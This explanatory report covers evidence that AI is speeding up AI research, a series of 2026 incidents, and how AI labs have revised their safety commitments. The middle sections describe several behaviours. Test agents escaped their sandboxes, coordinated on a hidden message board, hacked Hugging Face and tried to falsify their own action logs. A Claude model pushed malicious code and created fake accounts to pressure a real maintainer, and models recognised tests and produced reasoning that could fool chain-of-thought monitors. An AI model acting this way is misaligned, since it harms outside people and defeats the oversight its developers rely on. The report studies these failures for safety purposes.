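At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

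METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

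### Other explanations for the same curve

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests the speed-up may have little to do with AI helping researchers. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem in steps. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's models show a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, also found acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, apparently because of reasoning models.

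This fits METR's view of late 2025 better than its view of the present. The two explanations also imply different trends. A new training method can produce a steeper line that then stays straight, which is what nostalgebraist sees in OpenAI's scores after 2024. If AI is driving the progress, the line should keep getting steeper as better models contribute to the research. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell which is happening.

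dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would be a smaller acceleration, but still an acceleration. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that the jump was all there was. The unreleased models make that hard to maintain, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out.

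A measure from OpenAI has changed even more sharply. The company published how well 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

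This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast, because larger training runs or more training text resembling the company's code would also lower the number, and nobody knows how much useful ability a given drop represents. But reasoning training doesn't directly explain the change, because developers add it after pretraining. This makes it harder to attribute all of the recent acceleration to the cause nostalgebraist proposes.

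### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI also measures how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that in October its agents had completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models, which means running trained models for users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

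The low score on serving code does not fit neatly with the distinction Kapoor and colleagues draw. This work should be fairly easy to check, since a computer can test whether the code is fast and gives the right output, yet the agents usually fail at it. Whether AI can do a task evidently depends on more than whether the result can be checked.

Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, the 46% overstates how well agents would do across all research. If they hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise from 23% understates the improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) provides some evidence for the second effect, reporting that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time. Even so, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one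 human intervention, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced.

The company's researchers use the agents heavily. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November post the figure was $2,400. These numbers measure effort and cost, and how much researchers learn may not rise in proportion to their spending.

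### Why faster tasks do not mean equally faster research

Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. With an agent, the researcher spends half an hour (an invented figure) explaining the task and checking the result, then does the task by hand if the agent failed. At a 23% success rate, the researcher spends 2.8 hours on average, so the agent hardly helps. At 46%, the average falls to 2.1 hours, and the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. If tasks like this make up half of the job, the whole job goes only about 1.2 times as fast.

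A much better agent would have the same limit as a faster drug search, because the work it doesn't speed up would still take as long as before. If AI makes half of a ten-month research project ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 months, which is about 1.8 times faster overall.

| Share of the work that AI makes 10 times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Time then spent on the unchanged work |
|---|---|---|
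| 50% | 1.8 times | 91% |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 77% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 53% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 9% |

In the first row, the unchanged work takes up nearly all of the remaining time, so making AI faster at what it already does would barely help, while getting it to do more kinds of work would help far more. A bottleneck can therefore hold research back for years, then matter much less within a few months if AI learns to do the work causing it.

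OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use and success. Its September post says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

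Real research is less rigid than the table, because people can change how they work. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that if coding were half of the job and the other half could not go any faster, a sensible researcher would never produce more than twice as much code, because the rest would be useless. An eightfold rise suggests either that researchers are using code in place of other work, for instance by testing an idea instead of debating it, or that much of the extra code has little value.

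The same reasoning makes METR's estimate more impressive. If many things besides researchers' speed limit progress, AI must be speeding up the researchers enormously for progress as a whole to double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

- Models improve because of more training compute and because of better methods. If methods alone caused the doubling, they would have to be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling and its causes, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
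- Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and AI speeds up only the researchers, progress grows with the square root of their speed. They would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
- The easiest improvements get used up sooner when progress is fast, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. This brings the estimate to about 10 times.

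Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result but only weakly confirms it, because people are poor judges of such speed-ups. METR (2025) found in a trial with early-2025 tools that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it made them faster. Later tools are much better, so the trial doesn't show that the staff are wrong. In an earlier review of an Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) thought the answers were little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

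Cotra's result also depends heavily on the initial estimate of how much the pace of progress has risen. Suppose better methods supplied half of past progress. The first two steps then imply that researchers are working nine times as fast if the pace has doubled, but about three times as fast if it has risen by a factor of only 1.4, as in METR's calculation with all developers.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

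In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to greater computing power and organizational investment.

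In an interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 29 November 2026).

The two statements can both be true, and the simplest possibility is that they describe different things. A company can release models more often without improving them faster overall. If its index score rises by 12 points a year, that could come from two models that each gain six points or four that each gain three.

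AI could also be contributing a lot without speeding up overall progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab's progress would slow unless something made up the difference. Suppose Google DeepMind would have progressed at 70% of its old pace without AI's help, and AI added the other 30%. The lab's index would still rise in a straight line. If this explanation is right, the October finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because a further increase in AI's contribution would start to speed up progress.

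The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, especially when it makes the company's products sound impressive. The October finding therefore deserves more weight unless Google DeepMind publishes newer figures.

Google DeepMind's steady index is harder to reconcile with the doubling at Anthropic, but the companies may differ. A DeepMind employee told Axios, in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), that Google had not prioritized agentic coding while it was defending its search business from ChatGPT. A lab with weaker coding agents would get less help from them. The gap also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers combined. If the quality of the agents explains the difference, Google DeepMind should speed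 up as its agents catch up. Anthropic's acceleration should fade, however, if Google DeepMind's steady pace comes from a bottleneck that all labs share.

### Two very different forecasts

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts to much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its forecasters had published a model of AI progress less than three months before the assessment, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI progress would be 1.7 times as fast by November.

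The Forecasting Research Institute had put a different question to a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). It published their answers in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
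| AI Futures Project, November | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel's experts, April and May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters, April and May | The same | Median of 2047 |

The 2027 and 2050 dates are for different milestones. The 2027 milestone concerns only one occupation, AI research. Someone could expect AI to take over that work next year and still think that teaching, law and management will take decades, because AI lacks the data or experience to do them well. The panel's dates also assume that its milestone will arrive this century, so they leave out panelists' doubts about whether it will.

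The difference in milestones explains only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is about as broad as the panel's and harder to meet, since AI has to beat the top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The project's forecasters still give roughly even odds that AI will reach it more than 20 years before the panel's median date. Timing may explain some of this, because the panel answered before the Hugging Face attack and METR's assessment. But in August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, already gave even odds that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029, so the disagreement existed before the new evidence.

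Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their new dates. A straight extrapolation of the recent pace gives July or September 2027 for the first milestone. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Most of these methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so the results are not independent confirmations. If Anthropic's speed-up is closer to 1.4 times, or is a one-off gain from reasoning training, most of the dates would move later. The forecasters warned that they had worked quickly and might have made errors.

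Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tested such forecasts against the companies' internal data. He compared the length of task, in human working hours, that AI can finish 80% of the time. The length predicted from benchmark scores was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own research and 41 times what Google found. From June to October, OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how much real work AI can do alone, and it supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that open-ended work lags behind. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up, because AI that cannot finish a long project alone may still help a researcher finish it sooner.

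The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. If companies or governments did, 2027 could pass without either milestone even if the forecasters were right about how AI would have developed otherwise.

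## Do present safeguards work?

Rapid progress would be less worrying if companies could control their current models. The best evidence on whether they can comes from 2026, when models from several companies broke into real computer systems during testing. The damage was small, but the break-ins showed how alignment, monitoring and containment perform outside a simulation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

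In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, on one of 898 problems from a test called ExploitGym. Some of the problems may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack came from those 198.

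OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, which they also used to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organization.

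Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, so they kept going, looking for clues in Hugging Face's systems about how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

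The agents observed some limits. When one suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. Some agents left the board after writing that the hacking was unethical, and a few sabotaged transfers of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, although their written reasoning showed they knew the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped because it had no permission, then continued when another posted "GO".

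Wijk and colleagues also found agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents successfully tested this on a small scale. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but a falsified record could also mislead a human investigator.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance. They closed some of the routes and the tests resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July and concerned its own systems, where agents gained full control of a research cluster. The next day,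 OpenAI connected that incident to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) writes that they reached five customer datasets that appeared related to the test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. Hugging Face also found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped, though Dubach cautions that the agents may still have had the access to make one.

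### What failed at OpenAI

Alignment failed first, during training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that training then reinforced the cheating. Agents that were supposed to be isolated also sent each other more messages. The main model was a research system that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's short summary (2026) of the investigation.

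Containment failed because the agents found flaws, unknown to OpenAI, in a service the sandbox relied on. Monitoring could have limited the damage, but OpenAI did not use it in these tests, although automated monitors were reading models' reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test.

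These results suggest that OpenAI had useful safeguards and failed to apply them. But they are OpenAI's own results, and Greenblatt notes that the agreement with the outside investigators excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI also used what it had learned from the attack to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, and an incident that investigators have already studied is easier to detect than a new one.

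In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped again despite the repairs and that it had paused training a second time, as Gioino reported.

### Models used inside the companies

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, consider missing safeguards a common problem inside the labs. Chan told reporters that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents but did not name any. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said the Claude models that hacked three companies were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

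Developers have a good reason to turn off some safeguards during testing. If a model refuses to hack, its developer can't measure how well it hacks, and a developer that underestimates this ability may release a dangerous model. But this only justifies removing the refusals, because monitors that alert staff and sandboxes with no route to the internet don't lower a model's score.

Chan's claim is broader than the public evidence for it. The known incidents reveal gaps during hacking tests, while most companies' internal use of AI consists of coding and research. OpenAI says it was already monitoring a large majority of its internal coding agents, though outsiders can't easily check that. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish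 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Claude's incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide the behavior.

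Anthropic found the first three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found only in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This makes it less likely that worse cases remain undiscovered, but the search relied on Claude to recognize misconduct by Claude. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable".

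In a fifth case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake, for a hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

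Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were simulated. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the run from just before the attack, with simulated responses in place of the internet, and added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

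After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually told researchers who asked it directly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the edits did not lower the attack rate. Even with 16 edits, the model attacked in every sample when it resumed the task.

The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%, but it is clearly far lower than before. The model usually obeyed a direct prohibition, but without one it did not work out that it should stop. This is a serious weakness because nobody can list every harmful act in advance.

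Other models had the same fault to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all versions of Claude.

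OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their failures than most companies, which can make them look worse than their competitors. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Investigators could explain these incidents largely because the models had written down their reasoning. Such reasoning also makes chain-of-thought monitoring attractive as a safeguard, because it may reveal a model's plan earlier than its actions, which can look innocent until the last step.

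Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning can catch cheating far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. They also found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model. This matters because a company may not want its newest model supervised only by copies of itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also described monitoring a model's reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching its actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several competing labs, recommended further work on the method but warned that some misbehavior would go unnoticed.

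Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely on the method less than it used to:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, so it is harder to leave the reasoning free from pressure to look good.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
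- Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all. A monitor cannot read a plan that never appears in the text.

The incidents also show that what a model writes does not always give a monitor something obvious to flag. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote openly that their actions were unauthorized, but Mythos 5 often wrote, for poor reasons, that its target was fake. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

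They call this motivated reasoning. A monitor that accepts the model's excuse will classify the attack as a legitimate exercise. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in the company's earlier incident. Monitors therefore have to check a model's claims about its situation against the evidence, which is harder than looking for an admission of guilt. In many other runs, the models gave no excuse to check because they never mentioned possible harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacks in the replays included explicit reasoning about harm.

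Developers can also damage this safeguard. Baker and colleagues warned that if developers penalize a model for writing about cheating, it may keep cheating and hide it.

### Signs of improvement

Some newer models seem to behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays of the British incident, although Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often did. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned and attributes this partly to long-running research at OpenAI.

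Even rare misconduct adds up when a company runs many agents. If each run had a 1% chance of misconduct, 100 independent runs would have a 63% chance of at least one instance. In the Hugging Face attack, the runs also affected one another. One agent started the message board that 1,200 eventually used, and one agent's discovery of working credentials helped hundreds of others. A test that examines agents separately can miss this danger.

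### Models that recognize tests

Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done so well partly because it recognized the test. Its reasoning more often mentioned that its alignment might be under evaluation, and models that noticed this generally did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from awareness of the test.

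The scores could be misleading. Suppose two models never attack when they recognize a test, but attack 30% of the time when they don't.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it recognizes | 40% | 90% |
| Attack rate in tests | 18% | 3% |
| Attack rate in real use | 30% | 30% |

The newer model looks six times safer than the older one in tests, but it is just as dangerous in real use. Developers could compare only the tests in which a model does not mention being evaluated, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. This check will become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without words.

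Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the model correctly concludes that a target is simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt. A company could dismiss almost any bad result with this explanation. But Mythos 5 wrote that people were simulated when they were real, and some models say they are in a simulation even during ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says it has noticed the simulation.

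The same problem makes it hard to confirm Pachocki's claim about Astra. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay results because the model recognized the simulation too often for the researchers to trust its results. They included Astra in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often it recognized that they were simulated.

More realistic tests would help, but connecting a model to real systems can put other people at risk, as it did with Hugging Face and the British institute's maintainer. The institute is now trying to make its simulations convincing enough to compare Astra directly with other models.

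## Have the companies kept their safety commitments?

OpenAI had monitors that could have limited the damage at Hugging Face, but it did not use them in the tests that went wrong. A safety framework is supposed to make such lapses less likely by having a company write down in advance when it will add safeguards, hold a model back or stop training. The companies have followed many of the procedures in their frameworks. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their promises to stop, and the pauses and delays of 2026 did not result from those promises.

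### What a safety framework commits a company to

A framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. The company names a danger, describes the ability that would let a model cause it, tests its models for that ability, and says which safeguards it will apply if a model has it. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends strong protection for the weights of a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and stronger protection for one that could automate it.

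The companies use different thresholds for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's framework covers attacks that kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on safety, xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so its lower figures do not make it stricter.

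Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers, so someone has to judge whether a model has crossed one. The table shows who had the authority to decide in June 2026, according to the institute's summaries of the frameworks.

| Company | Who decides | Who else has a say | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Board and trust must approve some decisions | Review of procedures about once a year |
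| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | A board committee can reverse decisions | Security controls only |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "governance function" | Nobody named | None described |
| Meta | Chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk | Board oversees compliance; its power over releases is unspecified | None described |
| xAI | Not defined | Nobody named | None described |

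Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index have published no framework.

### The promises to stop

The strongest commitment in the early frameworks was to stop if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized the company's 2023 promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI made a similar promise in its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), as did Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) and Meta in its Frontier AI Framework (February 2025).

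| Company | Original promise | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or release of models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | No further development of a model whose risk remains "critical" after safeguards | Still halts development at "critical", but may relax its safeguards if rivals' are weaker |
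| Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if a model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready | Releases a model once the governance function accepts the remaining risk |
| Meta | Stop developing a model whose "critical" risk it cannot reduce | Keeps the "critical" category; executives decide whether to require more tests or safeguards |

The index's reviewers concluded that all four had weakened or voided their pledges. OpenAI made the narrowest change. The company may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if this does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, it says so publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

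Anthropic changed its policy more. In February, it announced version 3.0 and said it had learned a great deal in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The reasoning matches its June argument against stopping alone.

Some of Anthropic's commitments still apply whatever its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists them, including a promise to keep protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. These protections include classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. A security blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed in August an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic reported the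 gap itself, and it was a failure to carry out a policy rather than a decision to weaken one. But it shows that a company can fall short of a promise for most of a year without knowing.

Comparing risks with competitors makes some sense, because one more company withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if it is already freely available elsewhere. But every company can reason this way, and the small risks add up. Suppose rivals' models already create a risk of 10 in 10,000 of some catastrophe, and each of five companies relaxes its safeguards because doing so adds only 1 in 10,000. Together, they have raised the risk by half. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and the trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison.

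Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, went further in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, saying companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what OpenAI's framework allows, since its conditions forbid any increase in overall risk. It is more accurate as a prediction of how companies would apply such conditions under pressure, because their own executives would judge whether the risk had increased.

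Whether these revisions amount to broken promises depends on what the companies promised. Openly revising a voluntary policy is not the same kind of violation as secretly ignoring it. But people relied on the old text when making decisions. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter said that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had been clear and consistent, but another disputed even that, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

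A promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. If the company can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, outsiders should treat it as describing only what the company currently intends. The same applies to the new policies, including the parts that the companies now describe as firm.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI repeatedly turned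 down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI gave the team's work to other groups, and the four years run until July 2027, so the company could still argue that it will have used the promised amount on alignment by then. Outsiders would need its internal records to check. Fortune's report is still strong evidence that the team OpenAI created for this work did not get the computing power the announcement led people to expect.

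### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest comparison of the companies' conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, not relative to the industry average. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area scores, on a scale where 4.3 is an A+.

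| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The existential-safety grade is the most relevant to transformative AI. Reviewers looked at whether each company has published a credible strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, whether it monitors and restrains its own models in internal use, and whether it does relevant research and supports outsiders who do. They found no explicit strategy even at the top three companies, which scored above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. The grade doesn't estimate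 the chance that a company will cause a catastrophe.

The overall grades make the leading companies look better on this question than they should, because the index gives sharing information as much weight as existential safety. Averaging only the grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety, converted to numbers, gives roughly 2.1 for Anthropic, 2.0 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks to almost nothing.

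The reviewers relied on what companies disclose, so they could not always tell poor safety from poor communication. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify the companies' claims, and it did not try to grade how well they protect their model weights because the companies rarely disclose this. A company that publishes good policies but neglects them could therefore do well until someone finds out, while a careful but secretive company would do badly.

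The institute also campaigns on AI. It organized the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that call, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to discount the exact grades, especially as the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Those reasons matter less for the institute's comparison of the frameworks, which anyone can check against the published texts.

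The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the companies' responses to it, so some of the criticism may be out of date. For example, reviewers complained that outside testers finished checking OpenAI's models only after staff had been using them widely for some time. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

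### What Anthropic said about its own acceleration

Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The company published one in February and another in August, so it kept to the schedule. It is harder to tell whether the reports were accurate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

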